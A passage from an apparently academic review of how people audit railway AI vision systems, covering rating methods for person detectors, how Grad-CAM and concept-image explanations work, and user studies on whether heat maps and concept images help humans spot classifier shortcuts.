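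Beyond three images, the length of a miss had little effect on ratings. Across both kinds of miss in Experiment 1, the average rating was 68.9 when the detector missed someone in two images, 55.5 in three, 56.1 in four to nine, and 57.8 in all ten. The other two experiments also showed no reliable difference between three images and ten.

These results are consistent. If a detector misses someone in three images and finds them in seven, the seven successes raise the average of the single-image ratings. But people who rate the whole sequence seem to treat it much like a complete failure.

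Memories of emotional experiences can show a similar pattern. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* describes the peak–end rule, under which people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and little by its duration. Müller does not make this comparison, and the rule may not apply to a calm rating task. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* notes that the best-known demonstrations involve strong experiences, such as pain, and that the evidence from everyday episodes is weaker.

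A simpler explanation is that participants may have felt three missed images were enough to make the detector unreliable. They could not tell how much time three images covered, because Müller had chosen the images by hand to show visible changes and the time between them varied. The short and long misses also came from different scenes.

A gap in detection that is too brief to affect braking can greatly lower a whole-sequence rating. Single-image ratings avoid this problem and show where the detector fails, but they take much more work. The experiments needed ten ratings per sequence instead of one, and a minute of video at 25 frames a second would need 1,500. Müller finds it reassuring that the method that takes less work does not produce more lenient ratings. But an auditor also needs to tell a detector that briefly loses people from one that never finds them, and the whole-sequence ratings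 barely differed between the two.

### Better scales and instructions

The simplest remedy is to ask separate questions. Auditors could first mark every missed person and false alarm, wherever they occur, and then judge what each mistake could lead to. The marks would provide the counts that a 0-to-100 rating lacks, and the judgement of danger would be open to discussion. Software can calculate how long each miss lasted from the time stamps, so auditors need not estimate it.

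Auditors evidently need to be told more than what the system cannot do. The instructions should also explain how to treat cases where people are likely to stray from the task, for instance that a missed person on a platform counts as much as one on the track. The rating question could name the task, such as "How well has the AI found the people in this image?" These wordings are untested, so they are worth trying on images with known mistakes before an audit.

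Many participants also started at the top of the rating scale and took points off for mistakes, so a detector got no extra credit for finding fifteen people instead of one, or for finding someone who was very hard to see. Some participants praised the detector in writing for highlighting a person who looked like only a tiny dot to them, but a score already near 100 could barely go up. Müller proposes a scale with zero in the middle, or separate scales for good and bad performance. Either would help an auditor compare two detectors that both make no mistakes on easy scenes.

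Müller also considers showing the images in random order. Someone who has watched a person walk behind a bush knows that the blue patch between the leaves is a jacket, but a detector that processes each image separately lacks this information. Random order would be fairer to such a detector and probably lead to milder ratings. She doubts that this is desirable where safety is at stake. Random order would suit an audit of the detector alone better than an audit of the system that decides when to brake.

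Test images should include people of similar size and posture, in similar light, both in the train's path and outside it. Müller could not balance her sequences this way because so few railway image sequences exist, and she suggests using simulated scenes instead.

Even with better scales, auditors who see only highlights can tell that a detector has mistaken a safety vest for a person, but not why it did so.

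## Finding a hidden shortcut with heat maps and concept images

Heat maps and concept images, unlike highlights, are meant to show why a classifier made its decision. Researchers have tested them by training classifiers with a known shortcut and checking whether people notice it. People can often find a shortcut that is clearly visible and separate from the object, but they do much worse when nobody has warned them about it.

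### How Grad-CAM produces a heat map

Most user studies of heat maps have used Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids that record how strongly a pattern occurs in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer because that layer responds to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserves their rough position.

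The network first processes the image and gives each class a score. Let y be the score for "dangerous". The software then calculates how much y would change if the value in any one cell of a feature map went up slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Averaging the gradients over all the cells of a feature map gives that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ is feature map number k, i and j are the row and column of a cell, and Z is the number of cells. In the last step, the software multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

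L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it to show only the areas that count in favour of the class.

As an invented example, suppose a danger classifier with three feature maps of four cells each processes the image of the man by the signal box. One map responds to human shapes, one to brickwork and one to open sky. The gradients for the brickwork map are 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so its weight is their average, 0.6. The human-shape map has a weight of 0.2 and the sky map has a weight of −0.5.

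| Area of the image | Human shapes (weight 0.2) | Brickwork (weight 0.6) | Open sky (weight −0.5) | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Signal box | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Track | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Man | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The signal box is reddest, so an auditor would be right to suspect a shortcut. But the auditor sees only the last column, shown as colours. Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, and none is labelled "brickwork" or anything similar.

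The heat map is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 7% of the image's width. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, and the smooth result looks more precise than it is. A man and the rail a metre away may well fall into the same cell.

### Choosing concept images

The simplest way to get concept images is to pick one unit in the network, such as a feature map, run a collection of images through the network, and show the dozen that activate the unit most. If all twelve contain brick walls, the unit probably responds to brickwork.

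Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that a unit can be very active without having much effect on the decision. An existing technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score for a class and distributes it backwards through the network, giving each unit a share according to its contribution. Concept relevance propagation uses these shares to find the units that mattered most for a given image, then repeats the backward pass for one unit at a time to produce a separate heat map for each. Finally, it selects the example images in which the unit contributed most to the same class, rather than those in which it was most active.

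Ranking images by activation can give a different order from ranking them by relevance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a photograph of a brick station building activates a unit at a strength of 9 and the unit adds 0.5 to the score for "dangerous", while the photograph of the man by the signal box activates it at 6 and the unit adds 3. The station building ranks first by activation, and the man ranks first by relevance. Relevance is more useful to an auditor who wants to know why the classifier reports danger. Ranking by relevance can also give the same unit one set of images for "dangerous" and another for "not dangerous".

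Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the method with a classifier that recognises a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heat map is red over the bird's head, but this classifier's heat maps point to the head or upper body for almost any bird. The example images suggest that the classifier used a red spot, black eyes and dotted plumage, and that the dots contributed most. The researchers named these features themselves and acknowledge that the names are subjective.

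Because one unit may respond to several unrelated things, and several units to the same thing, *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) looks for combinations of units. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it, the method splits the network into a part that converts the image into non-negative activations and a part that converts those activations into a decision. CRAFT approximates the activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns, treats each pattern as a concept, and estimates how much each concept affects the decision. It can also divide a concept into more specific ones and map where each occurs in the image.

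In the example from Fel and colleagues, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". CRAFT traced the mistake to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". People often wear ski pants when shovelling snow, so the network had apparently learned to associate them with shovels. An auditor could hardly have worked this out from a heat map that was red over the astronaut's legs.

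### What 68 studies found about heat maps

Müller's review covers 68 user studies up to February 2024, 47 of which compared heat maps with no explanation. Heat maps improved people's performance in 26 of the 47, didn't change it in 33 and worsened it in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because heat maps could help in one condition of a study and harm in another. The counts also don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

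The results depended mainly on the task. Heat maps rarely helped people judge the image itself, for example to identify a bird species or find a tumour, and most experiments with medical specialists found the same. Results were better when people had to judge the AI, and most consistent when they had to find out whether a classifier relied on something it shouldn't. AI developers said in interviews that heat maps gave them ideas about which features a classifier used, but some stopped searching after finding one apparent fault in a handful of examples.

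The effect also depended on whether the classifier was right. In tasks about the AI, heat maps mostly helped when its decision was wrong and often had no effect or did harm when it was right. In tasks about the image, the pattern was reversed. One study found that heat maps helped doctors recognise a disease when it was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

This is discouraging for someone auditing a danger classifier. The decision about the man by the signal box is correct, and heat maps tend to be least useful to people judging an AI that has made a correct decision. Müller's review includes an exception, in which professional AI developers who were looking for faults learned from heat maps that a classifier could have a fault even while it classified the images correctly.

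The quality of the heat maps made little difference. For example, people who estimated the age of faces did no worse with distorted heat maps than with normal ones. Müller attributes this to the tasks, many of which didn't depend on knowing where to look, so even a perfect heat map would have been of little use. A lack of benefit in such a task is therefore weak evidence about audits, where the location of the red area can matter a lot.

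### Learning what a classifier relies on

Heat maps clearly helped people predict a classifier's decisions in one of the experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). The classifier was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to go by the background, such as snow or grass. The 242 participants came from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions for seven new images. Most groups saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test.

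Half of the classifier's decisions were wrong, so people could not predict them from knowledge of dogs alone. One control group saw no heat maps. Another saw maps, unrelated to the classifier, of the parts of an image that naturally stand out to the eye. These controls showed whether any colourful overlay would improve performance, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other classifiers. One distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, and the other often confused red foxes with kit foxes. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the third round. SmoothGrad averages the heat maps of several copies of an image, each with random noise added.

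| What participants saw while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

With Grad-CAM, participants correctly predicted almost six of the classifier's seven husky and wolf decisions, compared with about four and a half without a heat map. Nobody had told them that the background mattered. The experiment shows that they could learn the classifier's shortcut of treating snow as a sign of a wolf. It doesn't show whether they would have objected to the shortcut, because they only had to predict the classifier's decisions.

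For the foxes, none of the six heat map methods was reliably better than no explanation. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the ear is red for both species, the viewer still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which decision. In support, they found that heat maps were less useful the more similar the red areas of the two classes looked. The correlation was strong, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

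Heat maps that scored well on a common automated test of how faithfully they reflect a classifier were no more useful to people. So a developer can't use such a score to show that a heat map will help an auditor.

### Expected and unexpected shortcuts

An experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) comes closer to an audit, because participants had to say whether they would recommend a classifier. Later research cites it as evidence that explanations help, although its title is *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. ("Spurious correlation" is another term for what a classifier learns when it picks up a shortcut.)

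The researchers planted shortcuts by altering the training images of a single class. In one set of hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital's initials to the images of all the children in one age group. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, they made the same change to images from other classes and counted how often the classifier switched to the class that had been altered in training. They treated a classifier as flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time and as sound if it happened less than 10%.

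The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged dog breed classifiers. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts.

The experiment tested SmoothGrad heat maps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept scores, from a method called TCAV, show how strongly a class depends on concepts that somebody has chosen in advance, such as floppy ears. The remaining explanation showed the training images with the most influence on a decision. In a control condition, participants saw only the classifier's decisions. These are the median ratings:

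| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, with warning | Flawed, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had no warning or explanation, they were as willing to recommend the flawed classifier as the sound one. Heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating for the flawed classifier from 4 to 3 and left the sound one at 4. Later papers cite this result as the benefit of the explanations. Müller also considers it a benefit but notes that participants did not fully reject the flawed classifier.

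The title is also justified because 3 is only the middle of the scale, so an auditor who gave that rating would have doubts but would not have rejected the classifier. The median rating fell to 2 only when participants had concept scores and had been warned about possible shortcuts. Heat maps did not lead to rejection even with a warning.

Explanations can therefore make people less confident in a classifier with an unexpected shortcut, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that people will reject it. However, participants who saw the influential training images without a warning only became more sceptical in general. They gave both classifiers a 3, so their ratings did not distinguish the flawed classifier from the sound one.

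The medians are a rough measure because a few people can shift the median by a whole point on a five-point scale. This may be why participants with a warning but no explanation preferred the flawed classifier. The lower rating with heat maps was statistically significant for people without a warning but not for people with one. A warning is unlikely to make heat maps less useful, so this difference is probably noise.

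Concept scores have an advantage in such a test that they may lack in a real audit. Somebody has to think of a concept and collect example images before the software can calculate its score. If nobody thinks of hospital tags, the scores for the other concepts look much the same for a flawed classifier as for a sound one.

An auditor who already suspects a particular feature can also add it to other images and count how often the decision changes, as the researchers did. This test measures the feature's effect on the classifier directly and needs no heat map. For example, the auditor could edit the signal box into images of people far from the track and see whether the classifier starts to report danger. Explanations are most valuable before anyone knows which feature to suspect, but the evidence that they help is weakest in that situation.

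Adebayo and colleagues also compared heat maps by computer, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. When a flawed classifier relied on a visible tag, its heat maps scored 0.47 to 0.88 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blurred background, they scored only 0.13 to 0.35. Heat maps of sound classifiers often marked the tag too (0.41 to 0.81), although these classifiers ignored it. Red over a tag is therefore a reason to test a classifier further, but doesn't by itself prove that the classifier is flawed.

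The auditor's images must also contain the shortcut. The researchers advise using images that contain the suspected mark and generating explanations for the class associated with it. An auditor who checks heat maps only for images taken elsewhere on the line won't see the signal box highlighted in red.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to Adebayo and colleagues, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective after all. It proposes a way to measure whether an explanation method can reveal an unknown shortcut. This measure can rule out methods whose explanations contain no trace of the shortcut, but it doesn't establish whether a person would notice a trace.

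### Adding concept images to heat maps

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method by asking people whether a classifier relied on an artefact, a feature that was in the data by accident. According to Müller, Grad-CAM helped participants answer, but they did no better than chance with Integrated Gradients, another heat map method. Heat maps were more useful for establishing that the classifier relied on the artefact than for ruling this out. Participants did better when example images accompanied the heat maps.

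Müller found six studies that combined heat maps with information about concepts, and the combination worked better than ordinary heat maps in all six. But she points out that researchers often design such studies to show the benefits of a new method, so a neutral comparison might find a smaller advantage.

Concept images can also help an auditor test a suspicious unit. Achtibat and colleagues switch off the units that seem to respond to an artefact and check whether the decision changes. They can then search for other classes that use the same units. An auditor who found a signal box unit could switch it off and check whether the classifier still rates the man as in danger, without editing any photographs.

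### Why a watermark is easier to find than a distance

A watermark or hospital tag occupies its own part of the image and looks out of place, so if a heat map marks it in red, most people can see that something may be wrong. A signal box is just as visible, but it belongs in a railway scene, so an auditor could easily accept red over it.

A person's distance to the track is harder to show on a heat map because it is a relation between two things, not a region of the image. Highlighting the person in red would therefore not help distinguish a classifier that relies on distance and direction from one that reports danger whenever it detects anyone.

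Grad-CAM's formula makes this worse. In an image with one person beside the rail and another far back on a platform, a four-cell feature map for human shapes might have a value of 4 for each person, even though only the person beside the rail affects the danger score. If the gradient is 0.8 in that person's cell and 0 in the other three, the average is 0.2. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by this average, so both people get a value of 0.8 and the same shade of red. Methods that don't average the gradients avoid this particular problem, but they too can only colour parts of the image.

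An experiment in Müller's review fits this reasoning. Participants saw only the parts of each image that mattered most to the AI and had to classify the image from those. They found this easier when the class depended on a single object than when it depended on the relation between objects or on the scene as a whole.

Concept images can show a relation by repeating it, but viewers have to rule out other features the images share, such as daylight or the same type of jacket. In later railway experiments, the TU Dresden group tested whether people could do this with images of trespassers.

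People can miss a shortcut even when it is visible and separate from the object being classified. Müller's review includes a study in which some participants could not tell from heat maps whether a classifier had used the content of an image or a caption printed on it. A shortcut on the person would be even harder to find. If a detector had learned to find people by their blurred faces, as the makers of RailGoerl24 feared, the heat map would be red over people's heads, which would look reasonable.

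### How long people look at explanations

All of this assumes that people study the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) assumed so too in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, but found that many of their participants barely looked at it. The 283 people in their analysis used a table of data to predict whether university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

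In one task, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. It was also in the easiest task, where all the participants had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them.

The researchers estimate that participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. Compared with no explanation, a text explanation almost quadrupled the time, a bar chart roughly tripled it, and coloured highlights in the table less than doubled it. Some of the extra time for texts was presumably spent reading.

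The participants were not simply careless, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% for the first choice to 72.3% for the final one, and those who decided within two seconds did at least as well as those who took longer. A glance at the AI's suggestion was apparently enough for this task, but hard cases probably took more time, which would make quick decisions look better than they were.

Finding a shortcut behind a correct decision would take more than a glance at the heat map. An operator who sees the man beside the track and reads "dangerous" agrees with the classifier and has little reason to look closely. If operators behave like these participants, they will pay the least attention to an explanation when the decision is right but the reason for it is wrong.

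The study used tables, short tasks and lay people recruited online, so the figures may not apply to railway staff looking at images. Auditors should take more time than operators, since examining explanations is part of their job. They could also be asked to write down what each set of concept images has in common before seeing the next, which would at least make it obvious when someone had not looked.

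### Railway classifiers with built-in explanations

Some researchers build the explanation into the classifier. A prototype network stores parts of its training images, called prototypes, and classifies each new image by how similar its parts are to these prototypes. Grad-CAM and CRAFT instead analyse a network that has already been trained.

*Interpretable Railway Object Classification Using Part-Prototype Networks* (2026) applies this approach to obstacles and pedestrians in OSDaR23, the image collection from Hamburg. According to its abstract, carefully chosen changes to the training images improved precision and recall, and the prototypes are "visually robust". The abstract mentions no test of whether people can use the prototypes to find a fault.

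Prototypes leave less doubt about whether an explanation reflects the decision, but interpreting them takes much the same work as interpreting concept images. The network calculates the similarity between two image parts from its own internal features, so an auditor can see that it treats them as similar but not in what respect. If a prototype for "pedestrian" shows an orange safety vest, the auditor also has to realise that trespassers rarely wear one.

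## Concept images that generalise and concept images that are wrong

Concept images show what a classifier has learned only if they differ somewhat from the image it classified. Suppose a man is walking between the rails and the classifier reports danger. If the concept images show people standing, sitting and kneeling on the track, an overseer could conclude that the classifier reports danger for anyone on the track, whatever they are doing, which would be a good sign. The overseer could also conclude that the classifier can't distinguish walking from sitting. Müller tested how people respond to such images in an experiment with a simulated danger classifier.

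### One scene and five explanations

The 33 participants came from TU Dresden's pool of volunteers. They were 20 to 68 years old (average 29), and Müller describes them as novices. A seven-minute video introduced concept images using a classifier that recognises dogs. Müller made up the decisions and assembled the concept images by hand from five collections of railway photographs. This let her control exactly how the concept images differed from the classified image, and no method yet produces real concept images for an abstract category such as danger.

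In each of 60 trials, participants first saw a photograph with the decision "dangerous" or "not dangerous" and said whether the decision was correct. They then saw the same photograph with a heat map over the person, next to five snippets from other photographs. A caption presented the snippets as what the AI had seen. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job, gave the concept a short label and explained their rating in writing.

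The photographs showed six kinds of scene, such as someone walking towards the track or sitting on a platform bench. Müller combined each kind with both decisions and with five kinds of concept. These were the concepts for a person walking on the track:

| Kind of concept | What the five snippets showed |
|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on the track |
| Generalisation | people on the track, some walking and some doing something else |
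| Wrong action | people standing on the track, in all five snippets |
| Wrong relation | people walking on the track, next to it, across it or away from it |
| Irrelevant | people with similar clothing, such as blue jeans, but no track and no common action |

Since every kind of scene came with both decisions equally often, the simulated classifier was wrong in roughly half the trials.

### What Müller expected

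Müller predicted that generalisations would score as high as precise concepts, because they keep what matters most for danger, the person's relation to the track. She also expected them to score higher than wrong actions. This comparison is the most informative, because people who don't notice or care about the actions would rate the two alike. Wrong relations and irrelevant concepts should both score low.

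Müller had some reason for optimism. People describe groups of photographs more abstractly than single photographs, and they often prefer to describe behaviour by its meaning. For example, they may describe someone balancing on one leg at the edge of a track as "putting your life in danger". But pictures also encourage people to think concretely, and people who describe pictures seldom mention where things are. Müller still expected them to notice errors about the track, because a missed person's position had strongly affected ratings in her audits of person detectors.

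### A generalisation scored no better than an error

The table shows the average ratings, split by the decision and by whether participants accepted it as correct. The last row is the plain average of the four above it.

| Decision and participants' verdict | Precise | Generalisation | Wrong action | Wrong relation | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous", accepted | 90.8 | 78.5 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 44.3 |
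| "Not dangerous", accepted | 86.5 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 48.9 | 50.5 |
| "Dangerous", rejected | 40.7 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 18.3 |
| "Not dangerous", rejected | 33.1 | 25.7 | 33.1 | 23.0 | 14.4 |
| Average | 62.8 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 39.9 | 31.9 |

Generalisations scored 8 points lower than precise concepts and about the same as wrong actions. The experiment detected the 6-point difference between precise concepts and wrong actions, so it would probably have detected a large advantage for generalisations. It could have missed an advantage of a point or two.

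Participants did notice when the relation to the track was wrong. Concepts with this error scored about 15 points lower than generalisations, although both kinds varied one feature and kept the other. So participants penalised variation more when it changed the relation to the track, which is the feature that matters most.

On average, wrong relations still scored 8 points higher than irrelevant concepts, which Müller had not expected. The two scored about the same only when participants considered the scene harmless, whether they accepted "not dangerous" or rejected "dangerous". Perhaps a snippet of someone on the track seemed to fit a dangerous scene but not a harmless one.

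The similar scores for generalisations and wrong actions would be a problem in an audit. One classifier might report danger for anyone on the track, while another might mistake walking for standing, and these averages suggest that an auditor's ratings would not tell them apart. A developer who chose between classifiers by such ratings would also tend to pick the one with the narrowest concept images, even if overfitting had made them narrow.

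### What participants saw in the snippets

The short labels that participants gave the concepts suggest that they looked for the track first. For every kind of concept except the irrelevant ones, 87 to 96% of labels included the person's relation to the track, as in "person on tracks". Actions appeared in 56% of the labels for precise concepts and in 35 to 37% of those for the three imprecise kinds. Some participants hardly ever mentioned an action. Müller excluded the labels of two people who had labelled the classified photograph instead of the concepts.

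"Person on tracks" is exactly the idea that a generalisation should convey. But participants often left the action out of their labels for precise concepts too, so this label doesn't prove they noticed that the people were doing different things. Müller recorded whether a label contained a relation or an action, but not whether it correctly described what the snippets had in common.

The labels for irrelevant concepts are more worrying. These snippets shared only surface features such as clothing, yet just 42% of the labels mentioned one. Some participants just wrote "person" or "man". The low ratings show that participants knew something was wrong, but many may not have worked out what the classifier was supposedly relying on. An auditor can refuse approval knowing only that something is wrong, but a developer who has to correct the fault needs to know which feature the classifier relied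 on, such as blue jeans.

In their written reasons, participants mentioned the decision in 74% of trials and the concept in 88%. These are some of the things they wrote about the concepts:

| What the reason referred to | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Relation to the track | 12.9% |
| How closely the snippets matched the photograph | 7.2% |
| How dangerous the snippets looked | 6.5% |
| Railway infrastructure, such as platforms | 5.4% |
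| Action | 4.5% |
| How much the snippets differed from each other | 4.2% |
| Who the people were | 3.6% |
| What the people might be thinking or intending | 0.4% |

The shares are low partly because participants often wrote only that a good concept fitted, and Müller didn't count such general praise. But participants who commented on precision always complained that the snippets were not precise enough, never that they were too precise, and most of the comments about differences between the snippets were critical. Some gave a lower rating because the photograph showed a man and the snippets included women, children or workers.

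### Why variation didn't help

One of the three explanations Müller considers is that participants did not notice that the actions varied. This would fit the labels, but participants' complaints about differences between the snippets suggest that many did notice some variation.

Participants may also have thought that the AI's job was to find similar images, so that more similar images meant a better AI. The caption could have encouraged this by describing the snippets as "what the AI has seen". If those snippets show people standing, they look plainly wrong next to a photograph of someone walking. Müller suggests telling participants that overfitting is a serious problem and that the ability to generalise is desirable.

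Her third explanation is that the precise concepts may already have had the right amount of variation. They showed different people in different clothes, at different places and times of day. Snippets that all showed the same man with his left foot at the same height might have scored worse, but the experiment did not test this.

This third possibility limits what the results can show about precision in general. Müller's conference abstract, *The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI*, suggests that people may expect AI systems to be "maximally precise". The experiment supports the weaker claim that people preferred snippets with the same action to snippets with varied actions. Müller and Klausing concede a similar limit in their own experiment, in which even the most similar concept images differed in the person's identity and clothing.

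### Whether actions matter for danger

Müller and Klausing also make the more basic objection that a person's action can affect the danger, so participants may have been right to mark down a classifier that seemed to ignore it. The train drivers in *Beyond object identification* would probably agree, since they mentioned people's actions and movements together more often than their location. A man walking along the track may step off in time, while a man kneeling on it may not have noticed the train.

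Some of Müller's generalisations also changed more than the action. For a photograph of someone walking towards the track, the snippets included people already on it. For a photograph of someone standing on a platform, the snippets included people far from the track in other places. She concedes that her results therefore can't be attributed to actions alone.

If actions do matter, the 8-point penalty for generalisations is reasonable, but it is harder to justify giving wrong actions the same penalty. A classifier that ignores actions treats everyone on the track alike, whereas one that confuses two actions may make a specific and dangerous error. For a photograph of someone close to the track and looking away, the wrong-action snippets all showed people looking at the train. A classifier that makes this mistake would classify people as having seen the train when they hadn't. The published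 ratings are averages over all six kinds of scene, so they don't show whether participants were stricter in this case.

If actions don't matter, neither kind of concept should have lost points. The ratings fit neither view well, but they would make sense if participants disliked snippets that differed from each other as well as snippets that didn't match the photograph. The generalising snippets differed from each other, though they partly matched the photograph. The wrong-action snippets were consistent but didn't match it. Müller suggests something similar when she points out that the wrong actions were at least coherent.

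Participants again preferred matching actions in Müller and Klausing's experiment with 59 people. Their ratings averaged 57.4 when all the concept images showed the same action as the classified image and 51.2 when the actions varied. That experiment did not include systematically wrong actions, so the evidence that people rate a useful generalisation no better than an error still comes from the first 33 participants.

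People also seem to judge explanations outside transport by whether they mention the features they consider relevant. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a study of explanations for decisions such as loans, 19% of responses favoured or criticised an explanation because it mentioned something the participant considered critical or unnecessary. The railway participants may have done much the same. They already believed that the track mattered, and they objected when an explanation left it out.

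### Accepted decisions with bad explanations

Whether participants agreed with the decision affected their ratings more than the explanation did. Averaged over all five kinds of concept, accepted decisions scored about 41 points higher than rejected ones. The difference between precise and irrelevant concepts was 31 points.

As a result, a bad explanation for an accepted decision could score as high as a good explanation for a rejected one. Explanations that used irrelevant concepts averaged 44.3 for accepted "dangerous" decisions, while explanations that used precise concepts averaged 40.7 for rejected ones. With 33 people, a gap this small could be due to chance. The gap was much larger for "not dangerous" decisions, at 50.5 against 33.1.

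In the first case, the classifier might correctly report danger for a man on the track, with snippets that suggest it was responding to his jeans. In the second, it might report danger for a man on a platform bench, with snippets of other people on benches. The first classifier is more useful to someone who only has to decide whether to stop the train, but it should worry an auditor more because it could miss the next person on the track who is wearing a skirt. An ordinary count of false alarms would reveal the mistake about the man on the bench even without an explanation, but testing might not reveal the reliance on jeans if everyone on the track in the test images wore them.

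Participants paid attention to explanations even when they accepted the decision. When they agreed with a "dangerous" classification, irrelevant concepts lowered the rating by more than 46 points compared with precise ones. This is better than the heat map results would suggest, since those maps were often least useful to people judging an AI that was right.

The less obvious fault is more troubling. Explanations that showed wrong relations for an accepted "dangerous" decision had an average rating of 65.9, higher than any type of explanation for a rejected decision, even though the snippets suggested that the classifier disregards the track. An audit with a pass mark of 60 would approve this classifier on average. With a pass mark of 70, the classifier would fail and the generalisations would still pass. Participants' ratings therefore contained useful information about the explanations,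 but whether an audit would benefit depends on the pass mark.

The explanation made less difference when participants rejected a decision. The gap in ratings between precise and irrelevant concepts was about 41 points for accepted decisions and 21 for rejected ones. Similarly, Müller and Klausing found that matching distances and directions raised ratings more when participants agreed with the AI. People may not care much about the reasons for a decision they think is wrong. The scale may also have limited the gap, because precise concepts behind rejected decisions averaged only 37, so ratings couldn't fall 41 points.

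### One score for two questions

The large effect of agreement is not necessarily a bias. The instructions allowed participants to consider whether the decision was correct, and a wrong decision is a good reason to rate a safety system lower. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people think better of an explanation because they agree with the decision. Testing this would require separate questions about the decision and the explanation.

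Participants also judged the decision before they saw the snippets, and Müller didn't ask them to reconsider it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an irrelevant explanation would make an operator check an alarm again. An operator might not look at the explanation at all. Müller's participants had to label every concept, but many people in the study by Spillner and colleagues barely looked at explanations when they didn't have to write anything.

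The sample was small but adequate for the large differences in the bottom row of the table, because every participant rated all five kinds of concept. The figures in the rows above are less certain, because each participant saw six trials for every combination of concept and decision, and splitting these by verdict left about three per cell. Two participants had an empty cell, which Müller filled with the average of the others.

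Everyone saw the same 60 pairings of photographs and snippets, so an unusually convincing or confusing set could have affected the averages, and adding participants would not fix this. The rows also contain different scenes, since people presumably accepted "dangerous" mostly for someone near the track and rejected it mostly for someone on a platform. In a real audit, nearly all decisions should be right, so auditors would spend most of their time on cases like those in the first two rows.

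Müller suggests adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to the snippets, or showing several sets of concept images at once and stating how much each contributed. If one set showed various people on the track and another showed people walking, an auditor could see that the classifier used both features. It would be easier to check whether the auditor had understood this with a prediction than with a score. An auditor who understands that the classifier responds to anyone on the track should expect it to report danger for a person kneeling there.

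## A danger classifier that relies on the background

Participants may have been right to rate a classifier lower when its concept images showed varied actions, because what someone is doing near a track can affect the danger. The background is a clearer test because it shouldn't matter. In their experiment, released in February 2026, Müller and Klausing used concept images that either repeated or varied the background, along with three features that do matter. Participants rated the classifier no lower when the images suggested that it relied on the background.

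### Repeated and varied features

The 59 participants came from the university's pool of volunteers and were 19 to 61 years old, with an average age of 28. They watched a video of five and a half minutes that introduced concept images using a classifier that recognises dogs. The video explained that concept images could be too different from the classified image, too similar to it, or unsuited to the decision, and that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images.

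Each of the 128 trials began with a photograph of a trespasser and the AI's decision, "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Participants said whether the decision was correct. Five concept images then appeared beside the photograph, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. As in Müller's earlier experiment, the classifier and its explanations were simulated.

Distance was whether the person was less or more than a metre from the track, direction was whether they faced towards the track or away from it, and action was whether they were walking or doing something else, such as sitting or kneeling. The fourth feature was the background. A repeated feature matched the photograph in all five concept images, and a varied feature matched it in only two or three.

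Each of four features could repeat or vary, which gave 16 combinations, and participants saw eight trials of each. They therefore rated 64 sets of concept images with a repeated background and 64 with a varied one. The other three features repeated equally often in both groups of sets.

### Why a repeated background is a bad sign

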